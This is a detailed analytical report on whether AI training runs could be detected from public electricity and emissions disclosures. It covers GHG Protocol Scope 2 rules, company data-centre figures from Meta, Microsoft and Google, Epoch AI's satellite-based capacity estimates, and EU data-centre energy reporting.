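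Scope 2 also leaves out electricity that a company generates with its own gas turbines, because those emissions belong to Scope 1. A company's Scope 1 emissions can occasionally help rule out a run powered this way. Alphabet's Scope 1 emissions in 2025 included 58,900 tons of carbon dioxide. Even if all of it came from an efficient gas plant emitting 0.35 tons per MWh, the plant would have generated only about 170 GWh, too little for the small example run. This calculation applies only to generators that Alphabet itself operates.

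### The proposal to match electricity by the hour

GHG Protocol began revising the Scope 2 Guidance in 2022, largely because companies can match certificates to consumption so loosely. The 2015 rules call for certificates from the same market and "as close as possible" in time to the electricity use. In practice, companies use certificates from any time in the same year and from anywhere in a market as large as the European Union, or the United States and Canada together.

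The revision would require large companies to match certificates to their consumption in each hour. It would also require deliverability, meaning the generator must be on a grid that could plausibly supply the company's site.

The small example run uses 2,400 MWh a day, or 100 MWh an hour. Suppose its operator buys certificates for the same daily total from a solar farm that produces 240 MWh in each of ten daylight hours. Under the current rules, the run's market-based emissions are zero. Under the hourly rule, the certificates would cover only 100 MWh in each daylight hour, or 1,000 MWh a day. The other 1,400 MWh, at 0.35 tons per MWh, would add 490 tons a day, or 49,000 tons over the 100 days.

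GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* argues for hourly matching because, without storage, electricity must be used when it is generated. A company that covers its nighttime use with solar certificates is therefore claiming power it could not have used. Hourly rules would also raise the price of clean electricity when it is scarce, which would reward batteries and other sources that can supply it then. GHG Protocol concedes that annual matching can be cheaper in some contexts and still help finance new projects, but it wants companies to report such benefits separately from their Scope 2 totals.

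GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports low support for hourly matching as proposed, especially among companies and industry groups. The consultation ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and received nearly 1,100 responses, 62% of them from companies, industry groups and consultants. Many respondents argued that market-based emissions describe what a company buys and so need no physical link to the electricity it uses. Others worried about the cost of data and audits, or expected stricter rules to discourage companies from buying clean energy at all.

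The Clean Air Task Force (2026), an environmental group, defended the stricter rules in an open letter. It argued that making targets harder to reach is a strength of the rules, because progress becomes more credible. Some respondents wanted to go further and count only certificates from newer clean-energy projects.

This disagreement is mostly about the purpose of the market-based figure. Annual matching is defensible if the figure is meant to describe a company's purchases, but hourly matching is clearly more accurate if readers take the figure to describe the electricity the company runs on. Neither version is much use for finding a training run, because both still depend on purchasing.

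The objections have already changed the plan. In May 2025, the independent board that oversees the revision unanimously backed hourly matching, according to GHG Protocol's *Summary of ISB Meeting* (2025). By July 2026, a large majority of the board favored developing two market-based figures, according to GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026). One would require matching by time and place, and the other would keep annual matching with wide or no geographic limits. The board did not decide whether companies would have to report both.

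That month, Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) expected a second consultation by the end of the year and a final standard in 2027. GHG Protocol's chief executive, Tim Mohin, declined to give a timeline to Trellis, a publication on sustainable business. GHG Protocol expects to phase in the new rules over several years, so the 2015 guidance, still in force in late 2026, will probably cover most runs in the next few years.

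### Whether hourly electricity use would become public

Hourly electricity figures would reveal far more than a yearly total. Microsoft drew an average of about 2,400 MW in North America in fiscal 2025, so starting the large example run on previously idle chips would raise the draw by about a fifth. The same run accounts for only 6.9% of the region's yearly total.

Under the proposed location-based rules, companies would multiply metered hourly consumption, where they have it, by hourly grid factors, where free public ones exist, and add up the results. They wouldn't have to publish the hourly figures. GHG Protocol's summaries of the market-based proposal likewise describe hourly matching as a way to calculate emissions. The final standard could still require companies to disclose the underlying consumption, but nothing published about the direction of the work suggests that it will.

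The proposal would let companies that lack hourly data use a load profile, an estimate of how consumption varies over time. The simplest profile spreads a site's total consumption evenly over every hour, which would hide when a run started and ended.

The new location-based rules could make it harder to convert emissions back into electricity. Companies would have to use the most local emission factors available and, among those, the ones with the finest time resolution. To reconstruct a company's average factor, a reader would need to know where and when it used its electricity. The timing matters less for data centers with a nearly constant load.

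A separate standard might put some hourly information in public reports sooner. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which approves companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now, Trellis reported. However, *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reported in November that SBTi will require major electricity users to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation hour by hour. A company could meet such a requirement by reporting only a percentage, which would not reveal how much electricity it used.

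Hourly certificates might also provide information about a company's load. Google's *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* describes a growing market for granular certificates, which record the hour and place of generation. Google began testing them in 2021 and has helped fund upgrades at five major registry operators, four of which expect to finish in early 2027. The certificates describe a generator's output, but if a company matched all its consumption every hour, the number it used up in each hour would be close to its load. A reader could estimate that load only if the registries published those numbers by buyer and hour.

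### Google's carbon-free energy percentages

Google already publishes a percentage based on hourly matching for each grid region where it has data centers. It counts the clean electricity Google has under contract in the same region and hour, plus the clean share of the ordinary grid electricity that covers the rest. With L as Google's load in a given hour, C as the contracted clean supply that it can match to that load, and g as the clean share of the grid,

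carbon-free share = (C + (L − C) × g) ÷ L

The yearly percentage weights each hour by its load. Because the result is a ratio, the size of the load cancels out. If the grid is 40% clean, a region with a 50 MW load and 25 MW of contracted supply scores 70%, and so does one with a 500 MW load and 250 MW of contracted supply.

The large example run averages 164 MW when spread over a year. Adding it to the 500 MW region without new contracts would lower the score from 70% to about 63%. But a year with little wind, a delay at a new solar farm or a dirtier grid could also lower it by seven points.

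A reader who knew the contracts could go further and solve the equation for the load, here written with p for the published share:

L = C × (1 − g) ÷ (p − g)

With 250 MW of contracted supply, a 40% clean grid and a score of 70%, this gives the correct 500 MW. A reader who assumed the grid was 35% or 45% clean would get 464 or 550 MW, a difference of about half the run's average load. Real wind and solar output makes the error larger, because C counts only the output Google can use in the same hour, and calculating C requires the hourly load the reader is trying to find.

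## Electricity figures for individual data-center locations

Published electricity figures for individual sites would remove most of this guesswork. Readers could start from megawatt-hours instead of estimating them from emissions or percentages, and could compare a run's electricity use with a site total of one or two terawatt-hours instead of a company total of about forty. Meta has published site figures for years. Microsoft apparently first published them in 2026, and Google and Amazon seem to publish none.

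### Meta's figures by data center

Facebook (2021), now Meta, published the electricity use of each of its data centers from 2016 to 2020. Its site in Altoona, Iowa, used 342 GWh in 2016 and 980 GWh in 2020. Meta's *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025) continues the series to 2024, when the 18 data centers it names used 14.9 TWh, or 81% of the company's electricity. The largest, in Prineville, Oregon, used 1,728 GWh, an average of 197 MW.

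Meta lists each data center it owns separately once it is online, however little electricity it uses. Kansas City and Mesa, Arizona, both appeared in 2024 with less than 25 GWh each. Most leased data centers are combined into a single figure, which grew 40% in 2024 to 3.1 TWh. Their combined share of Meta's electricity rose from 11% in 2020 to 17%. The electricity for a run in one of these data centers would therefore be included in a total at least twice the size of the large example run, with no indication of where the run took place.

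Meta released its next edition on November 19, 2026. Scripps News' *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* (2026) reports that the company's electricity use rose 35% in 2025, and TechRadar's *Meta admits its 2030 net-zero target may not survive the AI boom* puts the total at 24.8 TWh. Meta still gives figures by site. The Luleå data center used 529 GWh, almost 13% more than in 2024, according to *Hållbarhetsredovisning* (2026) in the Swedish environmental magazine Miljö & Utveckling. Meta's reporting lag has grown from about 6 months in 2021 to almost 11, so a site's figure now appears roughly 11 to 23 months after a run ends.

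The series can also be used to check how predictable a single site's electricity use is. Sixteen of the sites have figures for every year from 2021 to 2024. If each site's 2023 and 2024 totals had been forecast by assuming the same increase in GWh as the year before, the forecasts would have missed by 99 GWh on average. That is less than half of the electricity used by the small example run and 7% of that used by the large one. The same method missed Microsoft's company-wide total for fiscal 2025 by 0.9 TWh.

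Only two of the 32 results were more than 240 GWh above the forecast: Clonee in Ireland and Prineville, both in 2023. So a small run added to a site's normal load would often be noticeable, and a large one would be obvious.

The cause of such a jump is much harder to identify, since a new building could have the same effect. Totals can also fall for no apparent reason. Electricity use at Meta's site in New Albany, Ohio, fell from 793 GWh in 2023 to 521 GWh in 2024, and Meta doesn't explain the drop in its footnotes. That drop is larger than the small run's total electricity use. The forecast also requires a few years of data, which the newest AI campuses don't have.

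### What Google and Amazon publish

Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* gives each campus's PUE for the latest quarter and for the previous twelve months. No other hyperscaler figure discussed so far covers a single campus over as little as three months. But PUE is a ratio, so readers can't work out from it how much electricity the campus used. Google's 2025 report lists a quarterly PUE of 1.05 for its New Albany campus. If a run there added 100 MW of computing load and 5 MW of cooling and losses, the PUE would stay at 1.05 whether the campus had been drawing 50 MW or 500 MW.

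The figures give a rough idea of a campus's age, because Google publishes a twelve-month PUE only after it has twelve months of data. The 2025 report lists a quarterly figure for Bristow, Virginia, but no twelve-month figure, so the campus was probably quite new.

Google's environmental reports also list water use by data-center location. A site that evaporates water for cooling uses more of it as its load rises, but the amount per megawatt-hour depends on the cooling system and the climate. Microsoft publishes both water and electricity use for its locations, and the ratio varies widely. In fiscal 2025, its data centers in Phoenix withdrew about 1,030 liters per MWh, those in Boydton, Virginia, about 116, and those in Dublin about 14. Estimating Dublin's electricity use from its water use with Phoenix's ratio would give about 1% of the actual figure.

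Amazon discloses even less and appears to publish no electricity figure for its New Carlisle campus. Techstrong's *Big Tech Was Green Until AI Needed a Few More Gigawatts* (2026) reports Amazon's claim that it matched 100% of its 2025 electricity use with renewable energy, but that percentage does not indicate how much electricity the company used.

### Microsoft's 29 locations

Microsoft's July 2026 fact sheet lists electricity use for 29 data-center locations in fiscal 2025, which ended on June 30, 2025. The following table compares seven of these locations with the two example runs and gives each location's average load over the year.

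| Location | Electricity (GWh) | Average load (MW) | Small run as a share | Large run as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boydton, Virginia | 3,114 | 355 | 7.7% | 46% |
| Des Moines, Iowa | 2,152 | 246 | 11% | 67% |
| San Antonio, Texas | 1,441 | 164 | 17% | 100% |
| Quincy, Washington | 1,382 | 158 | 17% | 104% |
| Dublin, Ireland | 1,309 | 149 | 18% | 110% |
| Phoenix, Arizona | 954 | 109 | 25% | 151% |
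| Atlanta, Georgia | 12 | 1.3 | 20 times | 123 times |

Dublin's presence on the list is notable because EU rules keep the figures that individual data centers report to the authorities confidential.

The 29 locations account for 15.9 TWh, or 43% of Microsoft's electricity. S&P Global's *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026) arrives at the same share. The other 57%, or 21.1 TWh, has no published location. The listed locations account for 56% of the company's electricity in North America, 36% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 13% in Asia, and at most 1% in Latin America.

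Leased data centers probably explain most of the gap, because Microsoft lists only those it owns and controls. S&P Global notes that leasing from other companies is a growing part of Microsoft's strategy, so the listed share could shrink even if Microsoft keeps publishing the table. Offices account for some of the rest.

Microsoft also leaves out its smallest owned locations and the electricity used in commissioning, the testing of new equipment before a data center goes into service. Together, the small locations use less than 1% of the electricity used by all the data centers Microsoft owns, or less than about 160 GWh. They matter little here because the small example run would use more electricity than all of them combined.

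A "location" is a metropolitan area or regional cluster, so one figure can combine several campuses. For example, the 2,152 GWh figure for Des Moines would be the same whether one campus used nearly all of the electricity or five campuses used equal shares. Meta's figures are easier to match to a particular site.

The quality of the figures is also uncertain. Deloitte's review didn't cover this part of the fact sheet. Some of the figures may be estimates based on capacity, and Microsoft doesn't mark which ones. Such estimates can't reveal a training run.

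### The example runs at Boydton, Phoenix and Atlanta

Boydton used more than twice as much electricity as the large example run needs, so the run could have taken place there. If it did, everything else at the location used about 1,674 GWh, or 191 MW on average, and the total load would have been about 691 MW during the run and 191 MW for the rest of the year. A steady load of 355 MW would give the same annual total. Distinguishing between the two would require knowing whether the location could draw 691 MW.

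Phoenix used 954 GWh, enough to supply 500 MW for 80 days, so the full 120-day run can't have taken place there entirely within the fiscal year. A run that continued past June 30 is harder to exclude, since part of its electricity would count toward the following year. The small run would use a quarter of the Phoenix total, which might be noticeable in a comparison between years, but Microsoft has published only one year of figures so far.

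In Atlanta, the small run would have used the whole year's electricity in less than five days.

The same check rules out the large run at all 29 locations except Boydton, Des Moines and San Antonio. San Antonio's annual electricity use exceeds the run's by less than 1 GWh, so the run would fit there only if nothing else ran all year. The small run would fit in 13 of the locations. These exclusions rest on unaudited figures and apply only to runs that fell within fiscal 2025. They also don't cover the 21.1 TWh that isn't assigned to a location, which would be enough for 14 large runs.

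### A campus devoted to AI

A site's electricity figure would reveal the most about a run at a new campus used only for AI. The total would include no email or web hosting, and the run would account for a large part of it. Microsoft's Fairwater sites come closest to this.

The Fairwater data center near Atlanta began operating in October 2025, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. It isn't in the table for fiscal 2025, which ended more than three months earlier. If Microsoft again publishes about a year after the fiscal year ends, the table for fiscal 2026 will appear around July 2027.

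Under its current rules, Microsoft's table may not include Fairwater Atlanta, one of the largest AI data centers in the world, because the table covers only data centers that Microsoft owns. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* describes a campus that the colocation company QTS built, with Microsoft as the tenant.

Local records provided more information, and much sooner. A Microsoft spokesperson told the city's newspaper only that the facility was in Fayetteville. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft’s newest AI ‘superfactory’ opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) reported, based on an open records request, that QTS's 615-acre campus was the only suitable site there with a permit for data-center occupancy. The article came out in November 2025, a month after the opening.

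The Atlanta Journal-Constitution also reported that Microsoft is developing another large data center in Union City, in the same metropolitan area, and has bought more than 480 acres nearby. If the electricity figure for Atlanta in Microsoft's table rises sharply in a future edition, the increase could come from these projects rather than from Fairwater.

The other Fairwater campus, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, should appear in the table because Microsoft is building it itself, according to *Made in Wisconsin*. However, Microsoft started up equipment there only in April 2026 and declared the first data center fully operational on June 23, a week before the fiscal year ended (Microsoft, 2026).

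Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* puts the first building at 369 MW of IT power, or about 443 MW for the whole facility at a PUE of 1.2. At full load through the end of June, the facility would have used about 808 GWh counting from April 16, when Epoch considers it operational, but only 85 GWh counting from June 23. The figure for fiscal 2026 could therefore vary almost tenfold depending on when Microsoft considers commissioning complete.

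Fiscal 2027 will be the first full year, and its table is due around July 2028. A small example run in Wisconsin from July 1 to early October 2026 would appear in that table 21 months after it ended. The run would account for about 6% of the campus's electricity if the first building ran at full load all year.

The large run needs more power than the first building can supply. Epoch expects a second building in February 2027, but Microsoft says its second facility there will be completed in 2028.

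### Why a campus total still mixes different jobs

Fairwater is devoted to AI, which covers several kinds of work. Microsoft says the Fairwater network's users include OpenAI, its own Superintelligence Team and its Copilot assistants, and describes the sites as suitable for both training new models and running finished ones. Microsoft can move capacity between the two as needed.

Training now involves several kinds of jobs. Microsoft lists pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data; fine-tuning, which adapts the model with smaller amounts of data; reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and receives rewards; evaluation; and the generation of synthetic data. Some of these jobs consist largely of running a model to produce text, as the chips also do when serving users. Even if a company reported a campus's "training electricity" separately, it would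 have to decide which of these jobs to count.

Microsoft wants the chips to be busy all the time. If it succeeds, the campus's yearly electricity use will be close to its capacity multiplied by the hours in the year, whatever the chips are doing. For the first building in Wisconsin, that is about 3,880 GWh. Sixteen small example training runs would use that much, and so would a year of answering Copilot users with no training. The yearly figure for a dedicated campus therefore mostly measures how fully the campus was used.

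A run may also span more than one campus. Microsoft has linked its Atlanta and Wisconsin sites with a dedicated fiber network so that they can work on the same model. Alistair Speirs, a general manager at the company, describes the aim as "a network of sites supporting that one job". If the two sites split the large example run equally, each would use 720 GWh. Under the current rules, Microsoft's table would include the Wisconsin half, because the company owns that site, and omit the Atlanta half, because it leases that one.

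### Epoch AI's estimates from satellite images and permits

Outsiders can learn about a new campus earlier by looking at its equipment. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, satellite images and its earlier research, then looks for building permits, air-quality permits and company statements. Modern AI chips produce so much heat that most large sites need rows of cooling equipment outside the buildings or on the roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the number, type and size of these units to estimate a site's power:

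IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the additional heat from power supplies and lighting. Satellite images of a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide. From this, Epoch's model estimates 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

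About one in five estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4. The specifications of cooling products allow for errors of up to a factor of two in either direction. When Epoch had another reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the cooling model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. That range probably slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch had adjusted the model using some of the same data.

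Misidentifying equipment can cause worse errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Fairwater Wisconsin for evaporative towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The standard Amazon data center has no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't cover it. This makes Amazon's sites harder to assess from the air, and the company publishes no electricity figures that would make up for this.

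Other researchers may also find the estimates hard to reproduce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images.

Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany shows what these estimates add. Epoch AI gives the following history:

| Date of the evidence | IT power | Buildings added |
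|---|---|---|
| October 14, 2025 | 76 MW | Building 1 |
| January 18, 2026 | 368 MW | Buildings 2–6 |
| August 31, 2026 | 471 MW | Four weatherproof tents |

At a PUE of 1.2, the large example run needs 417 MW of IT power, so by these estimates it first fit on the campus in the summer of 2026. But if the estimates are off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the true capacity could have been as high as 515 MW in January, which is enough for the run, or as low as 336 MW in August, which is too little. The small run needs 83 MW and would have fit from January onward even if Epoch's figure was 1.4 times too high.

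Converting this history to energy adds uncertainty, partly because the gaps between images mean that Buildings 2–6 could have started at any time between mid-October and mid-January. If everything in service ran at full load from October 14, the campus used between about 170 and 830 GWh by the end of 2025. That range is almost three times as wide as the small run.

Meta's own electricity figure for New Albany can't be used to check Epoch's estimate because the two cover different buildings. Meta reported 521 GWh there for 2024, a year in which Epoch's history lists no AI capacity in operation, so Meta's figure must include older buildings that Epoch leaves out. Epoch also includes buildings owned by QTS and Vantage, while Meta reports leased facilities elsewhere in its table.

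| | Meta's figure for New Albany | Epoch AI's estimate for Prometheus |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Electricity used in a year | Power capacity on a given date |
| Buildings | Data centers Meta owns, including older ones | AI buildings Meta uses, including leased ones |
| Margin of error | None given | Within a factor of 1.4, about 80% of the time |
| Time to publication | About 11 months after the year ends | About a month after the latest evidence |

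The last row comes from Epoch AI's page of October 2, 2026, which used evidence from August 31. If Meta keeps its current reporting lag, its figure for 2026 will appear in November 2027, more than a year after Epoch's page. Epoch now lists Prometheus at 676 MW, but it had earlier projected that same figure for November 30 from construction schedules, so the increase may not reflect a new observation.

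Epoch has also begun to use evidence of actual operation. An infrared drone video from August 31 suggested that 138.8 MW of the 200 MW of gas turbines installed at the power plant beside six of the tents were running. The roof vents of four of the six tents were also warm. The two signs agree well, at 69% of the turbine capacity and 67% of the tents.

Repeated flights could show when a group of buildings starts up or shuts down, which yearly totals can't show. They would be less useful for distinguishing users or jobs, because warm vents look the same during training and inference. For many sites, Epoch AI doesn't know who uses the chips or in what proportions, since cloud companies often keep this secret.

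The database is also incomplete. Epoch estimates that it includes 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. It concentrates on data centers that opened in 2024 or later, so it leaves out most older campuses like Boydton, where a capacity estimate would help interpret Microsoft's yearly figure.

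## What EU data centers have had to report since 2024

EU law requires almost every large data center in the EU to report its energy use to the authorities each year in a common format. These reports could fill the gaps in the site figures from Microsoft, Meta and Epoch AI, but the authorities publish only national and EU totals. About a third of the expected data centers filed in the first year.

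### Who has to file, and when

The reporting duty comes from the Energy Efficiency Directive (EED), which the EU adopted in September 2023. Article 12 requires member states to make data center owners and operators publish information about their facilities, except for trade secrets and other confidential material. It also provides for a European database that is open to the public only in aggregated form. Annex VII outlines what operators must measure, including energy, power utilization, waste heat, water and renewable energy. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* specifies the individual fields, with units and measuring points.

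The regulation applies to data centers with an installed IT power demand (the combined nominal power of their servers, storage and network equipment) of at least 500 kW. Any single EU site that could host the small example run (100 MW for 100 days) is well above this threshold, because the run needs about 83 MW of computing equipment, or 167 times the threshold. Germany sets a lower threshold of 300 kW. *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), notes an exemption for data centers that serve only defense or civil protection.

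The data center's operator files the report. The regulation distinguishes enterprise data centers, which serve only the company that runs them, from colocation data centers, where customers install their own servers, and co-hosting data centers, where customers use the operator's servers, as in most cloud computing. Microsoft would file the report for a data center it runs, even if OpenAI trained a model there. If Microsoft rented space from a colocation company and installed its own chips, the colocation company would file.

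A large part of the sector's electricity therefore appears in reports by companies that don't run the computing. Pb7's *EED Aligned Data Centre Footprint EU-27 countries, 2024*, an industry estimate based on the EED's definitions, puts the electricity used by colocation customers' equipment at 20.3 TWh, about 35% of the sector's total. Colocation operators may collect data from these customers through an "anonymous internal reporting mechanism", so the data need not identify individual customers.

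Operators must file a separate report for each data center, even if several share a campus. These reports are more granular than Microsoft's voluntary table of locations. But the regulation lets a single data center consist of several buildings, and not all operators file separately. Uptime Institute (2025), a technical organization for the data-center industry, reported that one operator had merged nine data centers into a single report.

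The first filings were due on September 15, 2024, and covered calendar year 2023. Since 2025, filings have been due each May 15 and cover the previous calendar year.

### What a filing contains

| Part of the filing | Main fields |
|---|---|
| Identity and design (Annex I) | Name, owner, operator, municipality, type, month and year of opening, backup arrangements for power and cooling |
| Energy and sustainability (Annex II) | Installed IT power, floor area, total energy, energy used by computing equipment, energy from backup generators, water, reused waste heat, renewable energy by source |
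| Computing capacity (Annex II) | Performance of the servers, storage capacity |
| Data traffic (Annex II) | Bandwidth, and total data sent and received during the year |

None of these fields identifies a tenant or a type of computing. The energy figures cover a calendar year, except that a data center open for less than a year reports only on the time since it opened and states that period. If a data center opened on September 1 and immediately hosted the large example run (500 MW for 120 days), its filing would show 1,440 GWh over four months, an average draw of about 490 MW. An official with access to the filing would almost certainly notice a load that size, whatever caused it.

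An official could also combine fields into two ratios, but neither distinguishes training from inference. Energy used by computing equipment divided by installed IT power gives the full-load hours, or how long the equipment would take to use that energy at full power. A data center that did only the small example run all year would have 2,400 full-load hours out of 8,760, the same as one running at 27% of capacity all year. Installed power divided by the floor area of the computer rooms gives the power density, which tends to be high in rooms full of AI chips.

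The server performance field may not help identify AI sites, because it relies on a standard test designed for ordinary servers. *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which consultants and researchers wrote for the European Commission, warns that the measure may have been too vague and could not capture the performance of servers built around GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. The field is therefore least informative about the machines a large AI run would use.

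The energy total can also include fuel. If a data center has its own cogeneration plant, which produces both electricity and heat, the regulation requires the operator to measure the fuel going in. If the plant turned 40% of its fuel energy into electricity, the large run's 1,440 GWh of electricity would appear in the total as 3,600 GWh.

### What the Commission may publish

The database uses the filings to calculate four ratios: PUE, water use per unit of computing energy, the share of energy reused as heat, and the share from renewable sources. The ratios don't show how much energy a site used, for the same reason that Google's PUE figures don't. New data centers often miss their design PUE while they are partly empty, according to a 2026 report by eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border and justice IT systems (*Energy-Efficient Data Centres*). A change in PUE can therefore hint that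 a site is filling up.

Annex IV lists the aggregates that the Commission publishes for each member state and for the EU:

- the number of reporting data centers and their distribution by size class
- total installed IT power, energy use and water use
- averages of the four ratios, overall and by type and size of data center

The regulation's confidentiality clause keeps the figures for individual data centers from the public, although according to Mondaq's *Data Centres*, each one is expected to have a public rating label by August 2027. The published totals don't break down energy use by size class. The top class starts at 10 MW, so a 12 MW data center and a 400 MW one are in the same class.

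Some figures for single sites have become public anyway. The Commission can show an average by type or size only if the category contains at least three data centers, but this minimum doesn't apply to national energy totals. In Croatia, Hungary, Latvia and Malta, only one data center filed for 2023, so each country's total is the figure for one site. Each of these sites uses only 6 to 8 GWh a year, and the small example run would use at least 30 times as much as any of them. If a data center large enough for a run were the only one to file in its country, its electricity use would also become public.

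The averages also reveal a little about the largest sites, because the Commission weights them by energy use. If w is the share of a country's reported energy that its largest data centers use, then approximately

average PUE = w × PUE of the largest + (1 − w) × PUE of the rest

Ireland's average PUE was 1.18. Its four data centers above 10 MW averaged 1.14, and the next size class down averaged 1.28, which is a reasonable value for the rest. These figures give the four large data centers a weight of (1.28 − 1.18) ÷ (1.28 − 1.14), or 71%, in Ireland's average. Because the published figures are rounded, the weight could be anywhere from 64% to 79%.

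Those four data centers' 71% share came to about 1,000 GWh in 2023, an average of 250 GWh each. A small example run at a data center of that average size would have roughly doubled the center's electricity use for the year but added only 17% to the Irish total.

### The first results

The Commission published its assessment of the first reporting round in July 2025. By June 20 of that year, 770 data centers, or 35% of an estimated 2,199, had filed reports for 2023. Together they reported using 14,088 GWh of energy.

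The 35% is a rough figure. The estimate of 2,199 data centers comes partly from an online directory that they join voluntarily, and nobody knows how many of the 2,199 are below 500 kW. The 770 filings also include some from smaller data centers that most member states don't require to report.

| Size class (installed IT power) | Data centers that filed |
|---|---|
| 100–500 kW | 101 |
| 500–1,000 kW | 140 |
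| 1–2 MW | 185 |
| 2–10 MW | 217 |
| Over 10 MW | 55 |
| Not stated | 72 |

The next table compares the reported energy with the two example runs for the whole EU and for six member states.

| | Filed / expected | Energy in 2023 (GWh) | Small run as a share | Large run as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 770 / 2,199 | 14,088 | 1.7% | 10% |
| Germany | 335 / 456 | 4,609 | 5.2% | 31% |
| France | 133 / 264 | 2,417 | 9.9% | 60% |
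| Ireland | 18 / 123 | 1,412 | 17% | 102% |
| Sweden | 7 / 103 | 636 | 38% | 227% |
| Netherlands | 85 / 192 | 575 | 42% | 250% |
| Luxembourg | 2 / 7 | 53 | 4.5 times | 27 times |

These shares are much higher than the 3–4% that the large run would make up of Microsoft's or Google's total, mainly because so many data centers are missing from the national totals. The gaps also mean a national total can't rule out a run the way a company total can. Sweden's reported total is less than half of what the large run needs, but 96 of the 103 expected Swedish data centers didn't file, so the run could have taken place at one of them.

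Year-to-year comparisons have a similar problem. The average reporting data center used 19.8 GWh, so 73 data centers of that size reporting for the first time would raise the total by as much as the large run would.

Another widely quoted total for the reporting scheme is 20.7 TWh. This is 6.6 TWh more than the Commission's published total for 2023, so it probably includes late filings or comes from a later reporting round. The small run would be 1.2% of the 20.7 TWh, and the large run 7%. The difference between the two totals is more than four times the electricity the large run would use, and readers can't tell how much of that difference is growth in electricity use without knowing who filed.

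The filings also varied in quality. The assessment rated the figures from 76.8% of the participating data centers as reliable. It gives an average installed IT power of about 17 MW, which would mean about 13,000 MW across 770 data centers, but its total is 3,739 MW. A few operators probably entered figures in the wrong unit. Greece reported 37 GWh, an average draw of 4.2 MW, but only 1.8 MW of installed IT power, probably because two of its six filings omitted installed power.

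Operators have since had to file reports for 2024 and 2025. The European Commission publishes the aggregated data on an online dashboard and planned to include a new assessment in a 2026 package on data-center efficiency. The latest assessment listed on its data-center page is from July 2025.

### Why the total is so far below the sector's electricity use

Estimates for the whole sector are several times higher. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* gives 68 TWh for 2024, a figure that comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA) but is often attributed to the European Commission. The Commission's *In focus* (2025) cites another IEA estimate of 70 TWh for the same year, and Pb7 puts the total at 57.9 TWh.

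Even the sector estimates are too uncertain to help identify a run. The three figures for 2024 differ by up to 12.1 TWh, more than eight times the energy of the large run. The European Commission (2023) put 2018 consumption at 76.8 TWh in a draft of the reporting rules. That is higher than all three estimates for 2024, even though the sector grew in between.

Data centers reported using 14.1 TWh in 2023, about a fifth of the IEA's estimate of 68 TWh. If the 35% that filed were typical, all 2,199 data centers would have used about 40 TWh, which is still 28 TWh below the IEA's estimate. A year of growth accounts for some of that difference. Pb7's estimate, which uses the EED's definitions, is about 10 TWh lower than the IEA's, so differences in definition may account for up to that much.

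Most of the rest probably belongs to large data centers that didn't file or filed incompletely. The clearest evidence comes from the Netherlands, where about 44% of the data centers expected to file did so, but reported only 575 GWh for 2023. Statistics Netherlands' *Data centres consume 4.6 percent of the Netherlands’ electricity* gives 5,100 GWh for 2024, nearly nine times as much.

Microsoft's Hollands Kroon site used 1,291 GWh in fiscal 2025, more than twice the total in all Dutch filings for 2023. Unless the site's electricity use more than doubled in about 18 months, most or all of it was missing from the Dutch total. Uptime Institute described Dutch filings by Microsoft and Google as incomplete. In Ireland, Microsoft's Dublin location used 1,309 GWh in fiscal 2025, almost as much as the combined total reported by the 18 data centers that filed there for 2023.

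The Commission's assessment gives several reasons for the missing reports. Germany and the Netherlands submitted their data late, and Ireland struggled to set up a collection system. Some operators had technical problems with the new database. Others didn't have their customers' data or had signed confidentiality agreements that kept them from sharing it.

Operators could also omit some figures in the first round, including total energy use, if they couldn't measure them and explained why. This probably made little difference, since 96.9% of the data centers that filed gave a valid figure for total energy use.

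Confidentiality agreements matter most when a data center has a single tenant, because the building's energy figure would reveal that company's consumption. According to Uptime Institute, hyperscalers that were the only tenant in a colocation data center told the operator to keep the data confidential.

Operators may also have little incentive to comply. In 2025, the Green Web Foundation, which campaigns for a fossil-free internet, wrote in *What we’ve learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* that it knew of no consequences for failing to report.

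### How long the EU figures take to appear

The Commission published the first total about 18 months after the end of 2023. The filing deadline was about eight and a half months into that period, and publication followed about ten months later. The filing deadline is now four months earlier, but the regulation sets no deadline for the Commission to publish the totals.

The table shows the delay if the Commission takes as long to publish as it did in the first round, and the shortest possible delay, which assumes it publishes right after each May 15 deadline.

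| | As in the first round | Published on May 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting lag | about 18 months | 4.5 months |
| Delay after a run | about 18–30 months | 4.5–16.5 months |
| Average delay, for runs ending at random times | about 24 months | 10.5 months |
| Delay if the whole large run falls in one reporting year | about 18–26 months | 4.5–12.5 months |

If the EU figures were published immediately, they would appear sooner than Google's environmental report, which takes about six months. At the pace of the first reporting round, they take longer to appear than Microsoft's figures.

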